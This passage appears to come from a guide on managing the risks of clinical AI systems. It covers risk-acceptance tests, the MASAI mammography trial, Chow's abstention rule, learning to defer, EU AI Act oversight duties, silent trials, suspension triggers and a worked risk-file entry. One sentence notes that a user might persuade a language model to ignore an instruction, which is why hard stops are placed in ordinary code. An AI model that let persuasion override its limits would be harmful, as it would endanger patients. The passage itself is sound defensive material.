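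The British test usually has an upper limit too. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally intolerable for a member of the public, however expensive it would be to reduce. HSE proposed this limit for industrial hazards, and a seriously ill patient may reasonably accept a higher risk from a treatment that could save her life.

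A team can use all three tests, because each prevents a different mistake. Comparing the system with a professional stops a hospital from replacing good care with something worse. Weighing the harms keeps many trivial improvements from counting for more than a death. The practicability test stops a developer from leaving a fault that would be cheap to fix just because the system is already better than people. All three require a reasonable estimate of the risk.

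### New victims and errors no professional would make

A system can pass all three tests and still injure people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose doctors injure 20 of every 10,000 patients and a system injures ten, eight of whom a doctor would have treated correctly. The system spares 18 people but injures eight others. Those eight could fairly complain that they were injured for the sake of other people's safety.

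If nobody could have known beforehand who the eight would be, the reply to them is fairly strong, because every patient had a lower risk with the system and would have had good reason to choose it. Vaccines raise the same problem, since a vaccine that saves many lives may occasionally kill someone who would never have caught the disease.

The reply fails when the people harmed share a feature that someone could have identified. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals with one shared model, patients with unusually shaped tumours went from having a small chance of a missed diagnosis to being certain of one, so they had no reason to choose the system. A team should therefore apply its tests to each group it can identify, as well as to all patients together, and keep a professional's review for any group whose risk rises.

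Some errors also seem unacceptable because no competent person would make them. The first version of AI Consult once interpreted "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject a system that injures fewer people than doctors do, because an injury is just as serious for the patient when a doctor might have made the same mistake. An absurd error may even be safer than a plausible one, because the clinician is more likely to notice it. But strange errors should have a separate entry in the hazard log, because pharmacists and nurses have learned to catch the mistakes that doctors typically make and may have no routine for catching others. A strange error can also be a sign that the system lacks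 some basic knowledge, in which case the team should look for other errors with the same cause before relying on the measured error rate.

### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in which relying on AI seemed beneficial, replaced part of an expert's work with software and measured outcomes that matter to patients. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still read every examination.

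The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Radiologists miss some of these at screening, and others grow quickly after the scan. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it did not increase the rate by more than 20 per cent.

*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
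|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher). The result therefore passed the test for being no worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48, so AI did not appear to miss more dangerous cancers in place of small ones.

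Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women had surgery or other treatment they didn't need. The trial has not yet followed the women long enough to show how many cancers belong to each group.

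Even so, this is much stronger evidence than an error rate from a test set. The researchers compared similar women, measured cancers that screening had missed, and included the radiologists' reactions to the software. The evidence applies only to the arrangement they tested, so a hospital that also removed the remaining radiologist would need a new trial.

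## Limiting, supervising and withdrawing the system

An organisation that has accepted a system's risk has to use the system only under the conditions in which it was tested, and be able to stop it when those conditions no longer hold.

### The order of controls

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to try first to make the design itself safe, then to add protective measures, and to turn to warnings and training last. For software that exercises judgement, narrowing the intended use belongs in the first step, because the system cannot misjudge cases it is not given.

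Take flecainide, the heart drug on Utah's list that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. A team could control this hazard in four ways, from strongest to weakest:

| Control | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower intended use | Remove flecainide from the permitted list | Patients without a doctor may run out of it |
| Limit in the design | Block renewal unless the record contains a recent normal heart tracing | The patient's heart may have changed since |
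| Check by a person | Have a physician approve each renewal | She may defer to the system |
| Warning and training | Tell patients to report palpitations | They may not read the warning |

Unlike the last two controls, the first two work even when everyone is too tired to pay attention. But the strongest control takes the service away from people who may have no other easy way to get the drug, so the team should estimate the harm from missed doses before choosing it.

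Designers should place limits outside the model where possible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that hard stops prevent Doctronic's system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. A determined user might persuade a language model to ignore an instruction, but couldn't use persuasion to get past ordinary code that checks a drug's name against a list.

Teams often end up relying on the weaker controls. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses software that marks and grades possible cancer on biopsy slides in National Health Service hospitals. One hospital did not let the software see patients' identities, so a result could be matched to the wrong patient, giving one man another man's diagnosis. To guard against this, the hospital used a design control in which its record system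 generates a unique link for each patient and the pathologist opens the result through that link.

The controls on the software's own errors depend more on people. The controls for all eight hazards in the team's table include training and instructions, and for seven the instruction is that the pathologist should make the final decision. For four hazards, including a cancer grade that differs from the pathologist's, the only other control is prior testing of the model. That may be enough here, since a pathologist still examines the slides and the team rated all the risks as minor or moderate. It would not be enough if the hospital let the software clear slides that nobody had examined.

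### Chow's rule for abstention

A system can also limit itself by abstaining, which means declining to decide and passing the case to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for this in the 1950s. Let p be the predicted chance that the system's answer is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral. Letting the system decide costs p × E on average, and a referral costs R. The system should therefore refer the case when

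p × E > R, or p > R / E

If a referral costs 5 and an error costs 100, referral is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5 per cent. Letting the system decide a case with a 3 per cent chance of error costs 3 on average, which is less than the cost of referral. At 8 per cent, the average cost rises to 8, so referral is cheaper.

The costs can be in money or any other common unit, but they should depend on the kind of error. If wrongly renewing a blood thinner costs 10,000 and wrongly renewing a hay fever spray costs 10, the thresholds are 0.05 per cent and 50 per cent. A developer who sets one threshold for every drug will refer too many hay fever patients and too few patients at risk of bleeding.

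To see the trade-off, suppose the system receives 10,000 cases. Its predicted chance of error is 1 per cent for 7,000 of them, 4 per cent for 1,500, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 40 per cent for 500. If the predictions are right and the person who receives a referral makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Refer when the chance of error exceeds | Cases the system decides | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
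| Never refer | 10,000 | 430 | 43,000 |
| 20% | 9,500 | 230 | 25,500 |
| 5% | 8,500 | 130 | 20,500 |
| 2% | 7,000 | 70 | 22,000 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

The first 500 referrals prevent 200 errors. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 per cent adds 1,500 referrals but prevents only 60 more errors, so the total cost rises again.

Doctors make mistakes. If a doctor would be wrong in 4 per cent of referred cases, each referral costs 5 plus an average of 4 for her errors, and the threshold rises to 9 per cent.

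A more serious problem is that the predicted chance of error may be wrong. Suppose 300 of the 7,000 most confident cases involve the heart drug whose maximum dose cardiologists have lowered, and the system is now wrong in half of them. It still predicts a 1 per cent chance of error for each and refers none of them. With the 5 per cent threshold, errors rise from 130 to 277, but the system still refers 15 per cent of cases, so a manager who watches the referral rate sees nothing unusual.

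Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar cases. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes methods that compare each new scan with the training data and return it to manual review if it is out of scope. Some of these methods estimate uncertainty by combining several models, or by altering the image slightly and checking whether the answer changes. Such a check might catch the newborn whose heart rate a model trained on adults misjudged. It would not catch the outdated dose, because only the guideline has changed. Somebody has to read the new guideline and block the system's use for that drug until the developer has updated the model.

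### Systems that learn when to defer

Chow's rule treats the clinician as equally good at every case, but she may be much better than the software at some and worse at others. A method called learning to defer accounts for these differences. The developer collects cases for which the model's answer, a clinician's answer and the correct answer are all known, and uses them to train the system to choose which cases to handle itself and which to pass to the clinician.

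*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two versions of this method on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of ill patients found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. The version that used the model's uncertainty deferred 36 per cent of patients, compared with 69 per cent for the version that ignored it.

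CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, works with an existing model and needs only that model's confidence scores. For each range of scores, it learns from past cases whether the model or the clinicians were more often right. In a simulation on old British breast-screening records, it gave 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. A simulation of this kind is weaker evidence than a trial such as MASAI.

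A more recent system stages liver fibrosis, or scarring, from CT scans. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early fibrosis. Choosing between the radiologist and the model reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0 per cent. The combination performed well on patients from outside the original data, though somewhat less well than on the internal test set.

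These savings may shrink in practice. A radiologist who receives only the 8 to 26 per cent of scans that the software passes on will see mostly cases that are difficult for the software, and may be slower or less accurate with them than the past records suggest. The software should also withhold its guess when it refers a case, so that she doesn't defer to an answer it has classified as unreliable. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which withholding some recommendations reduced automation bias.

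### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

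As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The duty about automation bias is weak, because a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still accept most wrong answers. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But the law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

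Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, which had been due to take effect in August 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices.

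A hiring system that is on the market before the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The same amendments replaced organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to take measures to support that understanding.

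### Green's argument against human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

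Organisations can easily get round a rule against solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Giving the employee real discretion may not help, because people often accept wrong advice and override good advice. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

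Green doubts that training can solve the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to recognise its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence.

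His second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe. An agency that wants to buy an algorithm can praise its accuracy, and point to the human reviewer when critics complain. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. This moves the decision to people who have time to examine the evidence and the power to reject the whole system. It also takes longer, and a public review may miss technical faults, so the agency would still need its own tests.

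### Giving the reviewer time, information and authority

Green's evidence shows that oversight often fails, but not that it always does. He notes that staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied that case in 2020. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. They could compare the scores with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

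Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work on what meaningful oversight requires. The reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the output, room to think, the authority to decide and an effective way to intervene. Many reviewers who failed lacked at least one of these. A physician who sees only what the renewal system gathered lacks information, and one with 30 seconds for each case lacks time to think.

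Green recommends improving or abandoning an algorithm that needs many overrides. This is good advice if the reviewer has the same information as the algorithm, but too strict if she has information the algorithm cannot get. A benefits officer who has visited a disabled woman's home may know that the man living there is her carer. If the software often misclassifies carers as partners, the agency should try to correct that, but overrides based on the officer's visits could protect claimants in the meantime.

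Under both positions, an organisation should measure how often its reviewers catch errors before relying on them. A hospital could mix 60 cases with known errors into 6,000 ordinary ones and have them reviewed at the usual speed and staffing, with a safeguard that stops any planted error from reaching a patient. If the reviewers catch 45, the estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 84 per cent. A cautious analyst would use 63 per cent in the fault tree.

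The hospital should also count the correct outputs that reviewers overrule. It could then repeat the test, giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers more time or access to hospital letters. If they catch no more errors than the other half, Green's doubts apply to that task, and the hospital should move to a stronger control.

A reviewer may spot an error and still let it through, so the hospital needs a different test of whether staff have the authority to overrule or stop the system. It can look at what happened after past overrides. If managers questioned every doctor who often overruled the system, other doctors will have learned to agree with it. The hospital can also run a drill in which a nurse presses the stop button at three in the morning, and time how long the system takes to stop sending orders.

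### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. The hospital can compare those answers with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Wrong answers put no patient at risk, and the system does not yet influence the doctors' decisions, so the records are a better basis for comparison than they will be after launch.

Kwong and colleagues (2022) described a silent trial of a model that predicts whether a blockage has caused swelling in a baby's kidney. The model had reached an AUC of 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The team found changes in the babies' ages, in how often each kidney was affected, and in the format of the images. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. Without the trial, the hospital might have discovered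 the failure only after using the model in patients' care.

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to the system's output, but it does provide real examples of the system's mistakes, which are better for testing reviewers than invented ones.

### Staged release

After a silent trial, the organisation can let the system act on a few cases and add more as evidence accumulates. Utah's pilot does this by moving from reviewing cases before the system acts, to reviewing them afterwards, to reviewing only a sample.

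The Utah office and Doctronic agreed to collect basic safety data first and add data on economic and public health outcomes later. Putting safety first is sensible, but most data on benefits will arrive only in the later phases. The state will therefore not yet know how much patients gain when it has to decide whether to relax the review.

Utah's agreement ties the phases to numbers of patients, but a plan could tie them to results instead. For example, a service might stop reviewing renewals of blood pressure drugs in advance after finding no serious errors in 3,000 of them, which would suggest a serious error rate below about 1 in 1,000. It would resume advance review if two serious errors appeared in the next 1,000. Drugs that few patients take would stay under advance review for much longer, as they should, because there is less evidence about them.

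### Retraining and supplier updates

An update can invalidate the evidence from every earlier stage. NSF notes that under ISO/TS 24971-2, where performance after release matters to safety, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to return to an older version and how often to check for drift. The manufacturer must also track versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data. Without these records, a hospital that notices more errors after an update may be unable to find out what changed.

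The specification treats retraining and continuous learning separately. A manufacturer can test a retrained model before releasing it, but a model that learns continuously may have changed by the time the test ends.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress created the legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

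- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for carrying them out, covering data, retraining, performance tests and how the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it can release the update without a new application. For example, it might retrain its scan-reading software each year on images from new scanners, provided the new version meets the agreed limits. It could not use the plan to make the software diagnose a disease outside the device's intended use.

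This arrangement lets patients benefit sooner from a corrected model, and the manufacturer has to set its limits in advance. But if those limits only require better average accuracy, they could allow an update that harms some patients. Suppose the old version makes 200 errors in 5,000 test cases, and the new one corrects 60 of them but adds 20 new ones. The total falls to 160, so the update passes. If 15 of the 20 new errors are missed tumours in women with breast implants, the update has made the device more dangerous for them. A good protocol would therefore require someone to examine every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

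A company that builds its product on another firm's language model can't return to an older version if the supplier has switched that version off. Before launch, the company should obtain a contractual right to advance notice of version changes and to keep the old version running while it tests the new one, ideally in another silent trial. If the supplier refuses, the company should record that as a hazard.

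### Incident reports

Some faults will be discovered after release only because a user or an affected party reports them. The law requires some reports. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a limit of 15 days for serious incidents with high-risk systems, or ten if someone has died. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal could qualify even if nobody was injured.

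These duties cover only a small part of what a team can learn from. If a pharmacist notices a wrong dose and stops it, nobody is injured, but the next pharmacist may miss the same error. The first pharmacist should be able to report it in a minute or two, and the organisation should tell her what happened as a result. Otherwise, she will probably stop reporting.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a standard set of details for each report, including the software version, the setting, the input, the output and its uncertainty, what the user did, what happened next, how severe the event was and which group of patients it affected. Where possible, the report should also give the number of times people used the system. Suppose three reports describe tenfold overdoses, all involving a version that doctors have used 2,000 times, while the previous version produced none in 40,000 uses. The update is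 then the likely cause. Without the version and the number of uses, the three overdoses would seem unrelated.

Some of these details, particularly what the reporter did with the output, may expose her own mistake. The hospital should use the reports for discipline only in cases of serious misconduct, as airlines commonly do.

### Triggers for suspension

Sebin and Karaman Sebin also link each stage of their pathway to indicators, a responsible person or team, a criterion for escalation and a response. The responses range from restricting the system's use or restoring an older version to suspending or withdrawing it. They give no numerical limits because these depend on the setting, so a team has to set its own and should do so before launch. Nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively.

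Chance makes it hard to choose how many errors should trigger a suspension. Suppose a service renews metformin, the diabetes drug, for 10,000 patients a month and expects two of those renewals to go to patients whom a hospital has told to stop taking it. If the service suspends renewals whenever it finds five or more such errors in a month, it will do so about once every 19 months even if the underlying rate has not changed. If it waits for seven, a false alarm will happen about once in 18 years. But if the true rate triples to six a month, the service will detect this in the first month 71 per cent of the time with a limit of five, and only 39 per cent with a limit of seven.

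The team can use both limits. After five cases, it would investigate and bring back advance review by a doctor, which is inconvenient but leaves the service running. After seven, it would suspend the service. Some events should prompt action the first time they happen. For example, one confirmed tenfold overdose from a software fault is enough to stop the version responsible, because the fault will happen again under the same conditions.

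### A staffed fallback

Suspending a system can be dangerous if nobody is ready to do its work. In August 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award A-level grades after the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers proposed. After protests, Ofqual abandoned the model four days after publishing the results and let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher. It could act so quickly because schools had already submitted those grades. By then, some students had lost university places, and the new grades left popular courses with more qualified applicants than they could easily take.

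If the prostate software's output is late, Jia and colleagues' fallback is for pathologists to report without it. This works because the pathologists still know how to do the whole task and have the slides in front of them.

A renewal service that has replaced its doctors has no such fallback. With 10,000 metformin renewals a month, it receives about 2,300 requests a week. If a doctor can handle 350 a week, it would need nearly seven doctors to replace the software. Suppose it keeps two, who can handle 700 requests a week, and a quarter of patients have less than a week's tablets left. The two doctors could handle all 575 urgent requests in the first week, but the patients left waiting would then run low too, so the service would need more doctors within a week or so.

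A service deciding whether to buy the system should include these costs. A manager who has dismissed everyone who could do the work will be reluctant to suspend the software, even after a clear warning. Doctors who stay on the payroll also need practice, so the service could give them a share of ordinary cases and run without the software for one day every few months. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list planned downtime among the subjects that still need research.

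### A completed risk-file entry

The entry below covers the metformin hazard for an imaginary service that renews 10,000 prescriptions for the drug each month. The numbers are illustrative, and a real entry would name the people responsible.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Renewal of metformin at an unchanged dose for adults who already take it |
| Hazard | The prescription history omits a hospital's instruction to stop |
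| Hazardous situation | A patient with weakened kidneys receives another 90 days' supply |
| Harm | Dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, possibly fatal |
| Control in the design | No renewal without a satisfactory kidney test from the past six months |
| Additional check | The system asks whether anyone has told the patient to stop or pause the drug, and refers her to a doctor unless she clearly answers no |
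| Information for the user | A label tells the patient to call the service after any hospital stay |
| Owner | Medical director, who can suspend renewals without further approval |
| Indicator | Wrong renewals found each month by comparing recent hospital patients' letters with their renewals |
| Expected level | Two wrong renewals a month; about one serious illness a year |
| Stopping rule | Five in a month: a doctor approves every metformin renewal. Seven in a month: suspend metformin renewals the same day. Any serious illness: suspend until the medical director has reviewed the case |
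| Fallback | Two doctors on duty, four more on call within a week, patients with the fewest tablets first |
| Restart | The medical director and an outside physician confirm that the cause is corrected and a silent trial shows no repeat |

The expected level comes from the earlier assumption that 10 of every 10,000 renewals involve a drug that a hospital has stopped. The team estimates that the kidney test will block six of these and the question will catch two more. That leaves two wrong renewals in every 10,000, or 24 a year. If one in 20 of these causes serious illness, there will be about 1.2 cases a year.

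Checking the hospital letters before the system renews the drug would be a better control than having a nurse look through them for mistakes a month later. If the nurse can obtain the letters, the service should find out whether the system could obtain them in time.
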